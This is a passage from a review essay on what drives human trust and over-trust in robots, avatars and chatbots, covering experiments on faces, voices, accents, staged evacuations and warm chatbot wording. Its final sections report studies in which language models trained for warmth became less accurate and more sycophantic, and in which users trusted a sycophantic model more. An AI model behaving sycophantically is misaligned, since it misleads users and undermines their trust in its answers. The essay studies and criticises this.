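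In a 2018 study, a standard accent led players to invest more when the agent was generous and less when it was mean. Torre and colleagues call this a "congruency effect". On their account, players expected the standard speaker to be trustworthy, so they rewarded an agent that met that expectation and punished one that did not. That would make the effect similar to the beauty penalty.

The later results don't fit this account well. In 2023, the standard accent drew the most money, even from players whose agent was mean. The Birmingham accent, which had softened players' reaction to a mean agent in 2018, drew the least. The researchers suggest that players might have formed a good first impression of these particular Birmingham speakers. But the researchers infer that impression from the investments it is supposed to explain, and almost any pattern could be explained this way.

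The 2023 experiment gives a rough measure of over-trust. A mean agent returned between 0% and 120% of each investment. If its returns averaged about 60%, players lost about 40 pence of every notional pound they sent. They sent 63 pence more per round to a mean agent with the standard accent than to one with a Birmingham accent, so the more prestigious accent would have cost them about 25 pence a round. The researchers found no sign that the influence of accent faded over the 20 rounds and conclude that it persists, although an experiment of this size could have missed a gradual decline.

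A cheerful tone of voice had no such effect in *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* (Knight, Lavan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recorded one man saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me" both cheerfully and neutrally. Listeners in a preliminary test rated the cheerful version as more trustworthy, at 5.29 out of 7 against 4.17. Eighty other people then played 20 rounds with a partner who used one of the two versions. They invested 7.68 units out of 10 in a generous partner with the cheerful voice and 7.61 in one with the neutral voice. With a stingy partner, they invested 4.00 units for the cheerful voice and 4.46 for the neutral one. The data were about ten times as likely if the voice made no difference to overall investments as if it did. The evidence from the first round, when players knew nothing else about the partner, was inconclusive.

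One reason for the difference may be that each of these players heard only one voice. Players in Torre and colleagues' accent experiments heard at least two, and Zhong and Shang's heard 24, which would have made differences between voices easier to notice. The same may have been true of the submarine assistant's pictures.

### Robots with voices and faces

In the third experiment of 2018, Torre and colleagues had 120 people play with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It spoke either in a natural human voice or in a version flattened and filtered to sound robotic. Players invested 8.13 units out of 10 in a generous robot and 4.5 in a mean one. They invested slightly more in the generous robot if it sounded robotic, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .068). They invested more in the mean robot if it had the natural voice, but only in the second half of the game.

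Mathur and Reichling found that the trustworthiness of robot faces followed the uncanny valley as the faces became more human-like (cited in Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018, *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*).

Ghazali and colleagues' own experiment varied a robot's facial expression. Seventy-two people each made ten choices about a drink for an alien, and a robot with an animated face offered to choose for them. The robot had either upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust, or downturned ones, which they tend to distrust. Making a choice cost one credit, asking the robot cost two, and a right answer won four, so asking was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points. Players did not learn which answers were right until the end, so they had no track record by which to judge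 the robot.

The face with upturned features scored 5.29 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, against 4.38 for the other. Players also asked it for help more often, in an average of 5.31 out of ten choices against 4.25, though this result was only just significant. They rated it about 2.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale, more than twice the gap between the faces in the 2017 quiz, so the experiment can't separate facial trustworthiness from attractiveness. Further analysis suggested that the face affected trust ratings because it affected how much people liked the robot.

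Trust ratings and requests for help were almost unrelated (r = 0.15), although the robot's face affected the average of each. People who felt angry at the robot or had negative thoughts about it gave it much lower trust ratings (r = −0.74) but asked for its help about as often (r = −0.02). Knight and colleagues also found that the voice listeners rated as more trustworthy received no more money. A designer who chose a face or voice by its trust ratings might therefore see little change in what users do.

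Players' beliefs also did not match their behaviour in the 2023 accent experiment. After the game, players rated new speakers with the same accents, and their ratings did not depend on whether an agent with that accent had just treated them well or badly. They had learned about the individual agent without changing their stereotype of the accent. If the same is true of faces, a user who has learned not to rely on one good-looking agent may have to learn it again with the next.

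### Why a clear record can outweigh looks

Conduct influenced trust much more than looks did in most of these games, unlike in the ratings from the 2017 quiz. The amount of evidence alone doesn't explain the difference, since Rezlescu and colleagues showed players nine past decisions, not many more than the quiz's six suggestions per round.

Part of the explanation is probably that each round of Knight and colleagues' game revealed more than each suggestion in the quiz. In the game, a mean partner returned 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% or 120% of the investment, and a generous one returned between 120% and 240%. Only a return of exactly 120% was ambiguous, and it came up in one round out of five. A player who knew this could almost always tell within two rounds whether the partner was mean or generous. In the quiz, all six of a reliable agent's suggestions together gave odds of only 4.3 to 1 that it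 was reliable.

People also forget, and if a participant in the quiz kept track of only half the suggestions, the typical odds would fall to about 2 to 1. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016) had participants invest money with 40 partners, meeting each one once. Half the partners looked trustworthy, and half of each group cheated. In a surprise test afterwards, participants who recognised a partner's face but could not remember how that partner had behaved tended to guess that trustworthy-looking partners had cooperated and untrustworthy-looking ones had cheated. A user who has lost track of an agent's errors may likewise guess at its record from its appearance.

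Remembering 40 partners is much harder than remembering two quiz agents, though. Surprise also partly corrected the bias, because participants remembered the conduct of trustworthy-looking partners better when those partners had cheated than when they had cooperated. The difference was small, but it appeared in all three experiments, including two in which participants had to classify musical tones while they played. An error by a trustworthy-looking agent may likewise be easy to remember.

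Participants did not have to remember the partner's past decisions, because the grid of blue squares summarised them beside the face at the moment of decision. But it may matter when people see the summary. Suo and colleagues describe a Chinese experiment by Li and colleagues (2017) in which people saw a partner's face and past behaviour one after the other. The face affected how trustworthy the partner seemed in either order, but the behaviour had an effect only if it came first. Users of an embodied agent normally see its face before they know anything about its record.

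None of these experiments gave some players a summary and others the same record piece by piece, so the advantage of a summary is an inference from comparing different games. If an agent gives advice, a summary of its record would help people decide how much to trust it overall, but not spot which answers are wrong.

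## Robots that make visible mistakes

A robot can fail more visibly than a partner in a trust game, whose failures the player sees as a sum of money. It can, for example, lead someone into the wrong room. In two well-known experiments, most participants followed a robot's instructions after watching it make obvious mistakes.

### A guide robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room and then staged a fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The volunteers, mostly students, did not know there would be an emergency. For some, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right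 one.

Once a volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing with its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started, but two never left the meeting room and the researchers removed two others from the study. The researchers then tested another 16 people with worse robot failures. The group sizes below come mainly from *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

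| What the robot did | People | Response in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the meeting room | 13 | All followed |
| Took a roundabout route to the meeting room | 13 | All followed |
| Broke down on the way | 5 | All followed |
| Stayed immobilised | 5 | Four followed, one took the marked exit |
| Pointed to a dark room during the emergency | 6 | Two went in, two stayed with the robot, two took the marked exit |

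Computerworld reports the result for the robot that broke down, and The Daily Dot reports four of the six responses to the dark room. The other responses follow from the totals in R&D World, which reports that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, three took the marked exit and two waited. Georgia Tech's statement that all the volunteers followed the robot is therefore slightly wrong.

The main experiment does not rule out that the earlier mistakes made a difference. Even if only 75% of people would follow a robot that had just got lost, 13 out of 13 would do so in about one experiment in 40. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake, because it pointed to a real exit and smoke in the hallway is a good reason to leave another way.

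The dark room is better evidence of over-trust. Furniture blocked the way in and there was no visible exit, yet only two of the six people left by the route they knew. Six people are too few to estimate how common such behavior would be, but they clearly responded differently from the other groups. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that only errors during the emergency itself could stop people from following the robot.

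### Evacuations on a screen and in a building

People had been much less forgiving in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people navigated a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. According to Georgia Tech, people in the simulations did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

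Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) describes a later virtual experiment that helps explain when a mistake matters. A robot guided people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then offered to help them escape. It either led them all the way to an exit or directed them to another robot further along. Some people also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows how many people followed the robot's guidance.

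| | One robot led the way | Robots passed people on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake reduced following by a fifth when one robot led the way and there was no crowd, and by almost three-quarters when a crowd was going the other way. People may remember a robot's mistake but act on it only when they can see an alternative. If so, someone who follows a robot after watching it fail may doubt it but still think it the best guide available.

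*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes a larger test in a building. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Again, nearly everyone followed (about 95%). The study compared individuals with groups, and two approaches to robot design, so its result mainly confirms that people readily follow a robot, not that they overlook its mistakes.

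An apology can also restore people's reliance on a robot without improving its performance. Wagner's slides describe virtual evacuations in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route said things like "I promise to be a better guide next time". Such messages worked well when the robot gave them during the emergency, as people chose an exit, and poorly when it gave them straight after the mistake. In one comparison, trust was about 70% with a late message and 23% with an early one.

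### A faulty robot in a friend's home

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested how 40 people responded to odd requests from a household robot when there was no emergency or time pressure. A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), describes the procedure more fully. Each participant arrived at a real house, supposedly to make lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot at home. The robot carried out some participants' choices correctly and moved smoothly, but with others it did the wrong thing and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

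The robot then asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and use the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account.

Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness did depend on the request, including whether they could undo its effects. The robot's obvious faults therefore affected trust more than reliance, the opposite of the pattern in the 2017 quiz, where the agents' accuracy had no clear effect on ratings.

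It is harder to say how much of this compliance was over-trust. The robot had moved around and followed commands badly, which is only indirect evidence about whether its owner wanted the letters thrown away. A guest might have thought a clumsy robot could still pass on its owner's wishes, especially if it had the owner's password. The guide robot's failure was more relevant, since it failed to find a room and then offered to find an exit.

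Kannan, Yu and colleagues, in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, ran a simpler experiment in which a robot fetched household objects and pointed to where people should put them. People gave the highest ratings to a robot that made two mistakes and then got the third object right, perhaps because it seemed to be improving. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, and the reported averages suggest that each group had only about three people. Participants hesitated most over putting a full bottle of dish soap in the bin.

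### Why did people go along with the robots?

The researchers suggest that the guide robot became an authority figure, which people under time pressure were more likely to trust. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Salem and colleagues' participants complied without it. Authority could help explain compliance in both experiments. Some participants in the home study brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

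Another experiment suggests that the robot's authority may come from the people behind it. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports on a University of Toronto study in which 32 people interacted with Pepper, a humanoid robot. They were more likely to trust its help when the researchers presented it as an assistant to a human authority than as the one in charge. This fits comments from the home study, where some participants regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer.

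People may also have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe. According to Wagner's slides, volunteers gave the staged fire low scores for realism. In the home study, 20% of participants explained their behaviour by referring to the experiment, and Salem and colleagues think the true share may be higher because they did not ask participants about this directly. Someone who assumes that a university would not put them in danger or let them destroy a stranger's post sees little risk in doing as the robot says. This problem is hard to avoid because ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger.

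Many participants seem not to have weighed up the request at all. Salem and colleagues classed 65% of their participants as being in "autopilot mode", because they said they were just following instructions. Some were absorbed by the novelty of the situation. Six of the 40 (15%) expressed regret afterwards. In the fire experiment, few people noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot.

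In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. The students did not know they were in a study, so they were not deferring to an experimenter. Less than a week earlier, they had all received an email warning about thieves who followed residents inside.

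Only three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in. When the researchers gave it a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 did. Ten of 14 groups let in the plain robot. In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, but people still helped it in 13 of those. The researchers suggest that the students may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger.

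People outside the laboratory don't obey every robot that speaks to them. Most of those who met the plain robot alone left it where it was, and many said they didn't know what it was for. A visible purpose changed how people responded. It may also have mattered in the fire, since several of Robinette and colleagues' participants said the lit-up "Emergency Guide Robot" sign made the robot seem more legitimate.

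### What appearance adds

A sign and a box of cookies are part of a robot's appearance, but they have little to do with beauty. They influence people by suggesting a role, much as the doctor's picture may have done on the diabetes app. The guide robot's designers chose its arms and sign to make directions clear, and people followed it. Heavy reliance on a fallible robot is therefore not evidence that people were charmed by it.

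Studies that vary a robot's face mostly measure what people expect of a robot they have never met. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, showed 74 people altered pictures of the Canbot U03, a small robot with screens for its face and chest. People found a cartoon face more trustworthy than a human one. Pinney and colleagues relate this to the uncanny valley, although the mismatch between human features and a toy-like body can also make a robot unsettling.

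Song and Luximon (2024), in *When Trustworthiness Meets Face*, varied smaller details of a robot's face. Each of 211 people saw one picture of a robot with round or narrow eyes and an upturned, neutral or downturned mouth, and rated how credible, sincere, honest, believable and convincing it seemed. On a nine-point scale, round eyes scored 6.02 and narrow eyes 5.51, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The upturned mouth scored 6.16, the neutral one 6.15 and the downturned one 5.02.

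A smile therefore did not increase trust compared with a neutral mouth, while a frown lowered it by more than half a standard deviation. This may also help explain the experiment in which people trusted a robot with upturned features more than one with downturned features. That experiment included no neutral face, so the difference could have come mainly from distrust of the frowning robot. A designer who compares a smiling agent only with a frowning one could easily overestimate the value of the smile.

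None of these people saw the robot make a mistake. When a robot does fail, an expressive appearance may make things worse. In an article in Fortune (2026), researchers report that lifelike cues lead people to treat an error as a "social violation", like a lapse by another person, instead of a technical fault. They recorded people's brain activity and found a coordinated response to expressive robots. According to Robohub, this response was absent in people who dealt with expressionless robots.

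These findings conflict with the earlier evidence of "trust resilience" towards human-like advisers whose advice gradually got worse. Both could be right, because a gradual decline is easy to excuse, whereas a single obvious blunder by a robot in the same room may feel more like a personal let-down. But a brain response doesn't measure reliance, so people who are offended by a robot might still follow it out of the building.

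Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) explain in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that people often assume a machine is perfect until they see it fail, and that this blind faith does not return after an error, although better performance can restore some trust. Lucas and colleagues have also found that friendly conversation before a robot's errors can lower trust, possibly because it raises expectations, which would make the effect similar to the beauty penalty in the trust game. This effect could protect users from over-trust, but only if they notice the errors.

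Some errors make a robot more likeable. Salem and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people found a humanoid robot more human-like and more likeable when its gestures sometimes didn't match what it was saying. Kannan and colleagues add that people also did worse on the task. Liking a robot for its errors is harmless if the robot is a companion, but it could be a problem if the robot's gestures are meant to show people where to put things.

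### Comparing appearance with performance across studies

According to Kannan and colleagues, a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that performance was the biggest influence on trust in robots. That seems to contradict the ratings in the 2017 quiz. However, factors with no common unit are hard to compare, even in a meta-analysis.

As in the quiz, the size of a performance effect depends on how large a difference in performance the researchers created. A robot that drives into the wrong room fails much more obviously than an agent that gives a few wrong answers. If researchers tend to compare good robots with terrible ones but change only the eyes or mouth of a face, that alone will make the pooled effect of performance larger than that of appearance.

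Effects of appearance are also hard to average because there is no agreement on how appearance should affect trust, whereas almost everyone would expect more accurate robots to earn more trust. A human face lowered trust in the Canbot, but a human doctor's picture raised younger people's trust in the health app. Averaging these results as effects of human-likeness could produce a figure near zero, even though appearance mattered in both studies. An average for "appearance" may also combine beauty, facial expression, human-likeness and signs of a robot's job.

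The choice of outcome matters just as much. In a meta-analysis that used their questionnaire, Salem and colleagues' experiment would count as evidence that performance affects trust, but in one that used compliance, it would count as evidence that performance makes little difference. Pooled ratings can show that, in the comparisons researchers have chosen to make, a robot's faults usually change people's opinion of it more than its looks do, but they can't show whether those people will stop doing what it asks.

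## Experiments with chatbots and AI-generated avatars

Most agents in the earlier experiments had a still picture, a simple animation or a plastic body. Software can now generate a lifelike talking face or copy a real person's, while many chatbots have no face at all. Researchers have tested both kinds. Realism and fame generally raised trust ratings, and a friendly writing style sometimes led people to accept more wrong answers. None of these researchers varied attractiveness by itself, so their results are only indirectly relevant to the 2017 quiz.

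### Lifelike faces

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness* (2025), Baake, Schmitt and Metag showed 491 people in Germany a one-minute video of an AI-generated presenter explaining research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was male or female and looked either lifelike or like a cartoon, but the script was always the same. Participants then rated the presenter's expertise, integrity and benevolence.

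The researchers expected the cartoons to seem more trustworthy, because a nearly human face might fall into the uncanny valley. Instead, the lifelike presenters scored higher on all three qualities, by about 0.2 standard deviations for expertise, 0.3 for integrity and 0.4 for benevolence. This pattern doesn't look like the attractiveness stereotype, which raises ratings of intelligence more than ratings of honesty or concern for others, so the lifelike presenters probably didn't score higher just because they were better-looking. But there was only one video for each combination of gender and style, and Baake and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out differences in attractiveness or in how smoothly the faces moved.

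Participants also rated the lifelike presenters only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the cartoons, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a face that could pass for a real one. Many participants answered "don't know" to some of the questions about trustworthiness, and the main tests seem to have included only about 400 people. The script described real research, so the higher ratings are not evidence of over-trust.

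An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?* (Seymour, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), people who watched an interview considered a human-realistic avatar more trustworthy than a less realistic one. But people judge an avatar more favorably when they only watch it than when they talk to it. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, reports four experiments on "digital humans", realistic animated figures that companies use for customer service. People who only read a description saw few differences between a digital human and a chatbot. When people used a commercial digital human, most of them found it uncanny or robotic or had trouble conversing with it. They felt more affinity for it than for a chatbot but otherwise judged the two similarly.

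In the last two experiments, a person operated a better digital human that users believed was an AI. Users still preferred a real person on video, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference after controlling for how realistic each one looked. This suggests that appearance was the digital human's main weakness, though it doesn't prove that people would trust the two equally. By contrast, users felt some affection for the commercial version because of its face, but its conversation disappointed them.

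Making an avatar's face more expressive can reduce trust. *When Digital Human Avatars Emote, Users Pull Back* (Stamos, Lamprinakos and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on avatars in health and tourism apps. People trusted an avatar less if it displayed emotions, and this explained why they were less willing to use the app. The effect occurred only among people who seldom see human qualities in objects. Perhaps they saw the emotions as faked by a program, while others accepted them as real.

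### Famous faces and gendered ones

In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on digital twins, avatars that copy a particular person, in customer service. Users judged an avatar to be more capable, benevolent and trustworthy if it resembled a celebrity, and they engaged with it more, although the service was the same. They also reacted less badly to its errors. In an earlier paper, *Celebrity at Your Service*, the same researchers used the actor Hugh Jackman as the celebrity. Customers forgave celebrity avatars more than other avatars after a mistake. The mistake did the same damage whether customers thought a human or an AI controlled the avatar.

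Much like the 2017 quiz, this design changed the face but not the quality of the service. Film stars are usually good-looking, but they are also familiar and often well liked, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these qualities. The celebrity's face raised ratings of benevolence and integrity as well as ability. Beauty alone is unlikely to do this, so familiarity or affection is the more likely explanation. To test the effect of attractiveness, researchers would need to compare faces that are equally famous or equally unknown.

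Fame may not help an agent that consistently performs badly. In *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase Decisions*, Qi, Wang and Tang (2026) compared digital twins of celebrities, digital twins of experts and anonymous, realistic digital humans that recommended products. When the agents were not very intelligent, the anonymous ones earned the most emotional trust, and identity made no significant difference to cognitive trust. When the agents were more intelligent, the experts earned the most cognitive trust, and both experts and celebrities earned more emotional trust than the anonymous agents.

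An incompetent agent with a celebrity's face may disappoint people who expected more, an effect like the beauty penalty in the trust game. This seems to conflict with the finding that customers forgive celebrities' mistakes, unless people excuse occasional mistakes but not constant incompetence. When the face is an expert's, however, customers may reasonably assume that the expert helped to build the agent or at least approved of it.

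An avatar's apparent gender also affects ratings. Baake and colleagues' participants rated the male presenters as more expert than the female ones (p = .007), but no more benevolent. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) had people evaluate assistants doing stereotypically masculine or feminine tasks. Participants rated assistants they saw as very feminine as the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones, while the credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. A designer who compares a beautiful woman's face with a plain man's would therefore learn little about the effect of beauty, because the faces also differ in gender.

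These experiments mostly measured opinions and intentions, and none established how often people accepted wrong advice. Studies of text-based agents provide better evidence on that.

### What people expect of an agent without a face

Even an agent without a face benefits from people's beliefs about what computers are good at. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming ran seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched a person and an artificial agent make choices and guessed how confident each was. In the first experiment, 113 participants watched a person and a robot try to find a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. The two performed identically, but participants put the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 on average and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy.

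The difference remained in the third experiment, in which participants saw no pictures and the researchers merely described one agent as a computer algorithm. The averages were 57 and 48. The gap was smaller, at 63 against 59, when the agents judged which of two countries had more people. It disappeared overall when the agents had to name the emotion on a face, a task people may not expect computers to do well.

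In another of the experiments, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one that was right 79% of the time and one that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the first as more confident (59 against 55), so an outdated record can keep affecting how confident an agent seems. Participants in several experiments also took quick answers as a sign of confidence. A chatbot that answers hard questions as fast as easy ones may therefore seem equally sure of both.

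Colombatto and Fleming also let 52 people revise their own choices after seeing another agent's. They report that participants switched more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. This result needs checking, because the averages they give imply that participants switched in more than half of disagreements, but the actual rate was only 29.5%. Even if the algorithm had an advantage, people mostly kept their own answers, which fits the earlier evidence that people often take too little AI advice.

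### Friendly wording

In text, style is the nearest thing to looks. Praise and emojis can make a chatbot more pleasant, but they don't help the user tell whether an answer is right. (Wording that expresses uncertainty is different, because it can help users find the errors.)

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. Each came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the correct one, a tigress from Champawat. Participants could also search the web or ask other chatbots, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

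Each participant saw either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by having a chatbot rewrite the neutral ones, so the facts stayed the same. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly friendly.

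Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but warmth raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by almost as much (p = .057). The table gives rough figures for a typical participant and question, worked out from the researchers' statistical models. It uses the same measures as the comparison of users A and B.

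| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 35% | 53% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.15 | −0.57 |

Warmth barely changed how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them more willing to accept both. One would expect this of a pleasant face, and it is more direct evidence of over-trust than anything in the 2017 quiz. If a chatbot were wrong half the time, warmth would reduce good decisions from about 70 in 100 to 66. If it were right 90% of the time, warmth would increase good decisions from about 74 in 100 to 82, although users would also accept roughly five wrong answers instead of four.

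These estimates are uncertain. Both p-values are close to .05, and the models adjust for participants' confidence and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so the chatbot's warmth may have affected the ratings too. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not clearly reduce the share of questions people got right (p = .347), probably because many who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

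The warm style does not seem to have worked by discouraging people from checking. A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. Eighty-two of them looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, which suggests that checking is largely a habit people already have. People who already trusted chatbots opened fewer outside sources, while warmth had no detectable effect. Looking at ordinary websites did not clearly improve accuracy. Online sources conflict on these questions, so a search could easily turn up support for the wrong answer.

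### False health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested the effect of conversational style. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one prompt from a list and received false advice, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry's Penn State article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

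Participants found the misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, this style suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. This effect is odd for a claim about chemotherapy, where intuition and feeling are of little use. Colombatto and Fleming's participants expected more of machines on factual tasks, so a less machine-like assistant might have seemed less credible. People may not separate an adviser's manner from its knowledge.

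The researchers also tested ways for people to check the information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that it might be incorrect, some had to press a verification button before continuing, some had an optional button, and the rest had nothing. The assistant lost credibility only with people who pressed a button, so the warning icon was not enough by itself. Nearly half of the participants with the optional button pressed it.

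People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so pressing the button may partly reflect their doubt rather than cause it. The compulsory button is a fairer test because it was assigned at random. The optional button is also weaker in practice because about half of users would not see the correction.

Every answer was false, so any increase in suspicion counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore cannot show whether verification helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them less trusting in general. Researchers could test this by putting the same buttons beside true advice, which should become more credible after a check. The main outcome was a credibility rating after a single exchange, so it is also unclear how many people would act on the assistant's advice.

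### An assistant that contradicts experts

Warmth did not affect decisions in another experiment by the group that ran the six-question quiz. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang told 407 people in the United Kingdom about an imaginary city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant and then decided again.

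The assistant always used the same arguments against the experts. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. For some participants, it also "contextualised" its explanations with comparisons from their work, studies or hobbies. For example, a nurse might have heard the flood risks explained in terms of patients.

Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds, depending on the version of the assistant, compared with only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it. Neither warmth (p = .607) nor contextualisation (p = .900) had a detectable effect on these decisions. The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and contextualisation each weakened that effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one.

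The flood-barrier task had no correct answer, so siding with the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. Warmth may have made no difference in this task because participants heard arguments from both sides and could weigh them. In the quiz, someone who had no idea which animal killed the most people had less to go on besides the chatbot's word. A simpler possibility is that chance exaggerated the effect in the quiz.

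Trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people followed it (p = .040), but emotional trust did not. This fits the idea that feelings affect what people say about an agent more than what they do with its advice. However, the two trust scores shared about 60% of their variation, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so those who had followed the assistant had a motive to call it competent. Participants who reported knowing more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more, so their questionnaire answers would again have been a misleading guide to their behavior.

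### A week of texting

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, too short for much of a relationship to form. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues had people text two partners every day for a week. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI. The researchers analysed results from 22 people, after ten others dropped out.

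Overall, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human partner (p = .007). The difference was clearer for emotional trust (p = .004) than for how reliable the partner seemed (p = .076). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

In this small sample, those percentages mean that ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. The difference would be statistically significant if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's (p ≈ .03), but not if none of them did (p ≈ .18). The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may just have wanted the productivity app more.

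Still, the higher trust ratings are notable because the AI had no face or voice. They don't show how much people would trust the same partner if they knew it was an AI. Installing a harmless app also differs from accepting wrong advice, although real scammers exploit this kind of compliance.

### When training for warmth changes the answers

The 2017 researchers could change an agent's face without changing what it said. Rewriting a chatbot's answers in a friendlier tone is similar if the facts stay the same. But training the underlying model to be friendlier can also change how often it is right.

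For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers wrote instructions for rewriting replies with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend. The rewritten replies had to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, preserve every factual detail and stay about the same length, without using emojis. Models trained to be warm still became less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not the users were right.

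A model can lose accuracy even when it learns from replies whose facts were left unchanged, plausibly because learning to validate people's feelings also makes it less likely to contradict them. That may be harmless or even kind when someone is grieving, but it could be dangerous when someone wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together.

Such training could increase over-trust both by making users more likely to accept wrong answers and by making wrong answers more common. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its users accept wrong answers at the rates in the table above. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about 7 wrong ones from the neutral version and about 11 from a version that differed only in wording. If training for warmth also reduced accuracy to 70%, an illustrative figure, they would accept about 16. A company that measured only how much people trusted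 the chatbot might see the same improvement from the reworded version and the less accurate one.

Models trained to be warm also make it harder for researchers to explain a rise in trust. People might trust the chatbot more because they like its tone or because they like hearing that they are right. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the changed answers, researchers could take answers from the original model and the warm-trained one, write both sets in a neutral and a warm style, and show each version to different people.

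People seem to find agreement attractive in itself. In two of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people interacted with either a sycophantic model or one less likely to take their side. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its responses as better and said they would be more likely to use it again. Those who interacted with it also became less willing to take steps to repair a conflict with another person.

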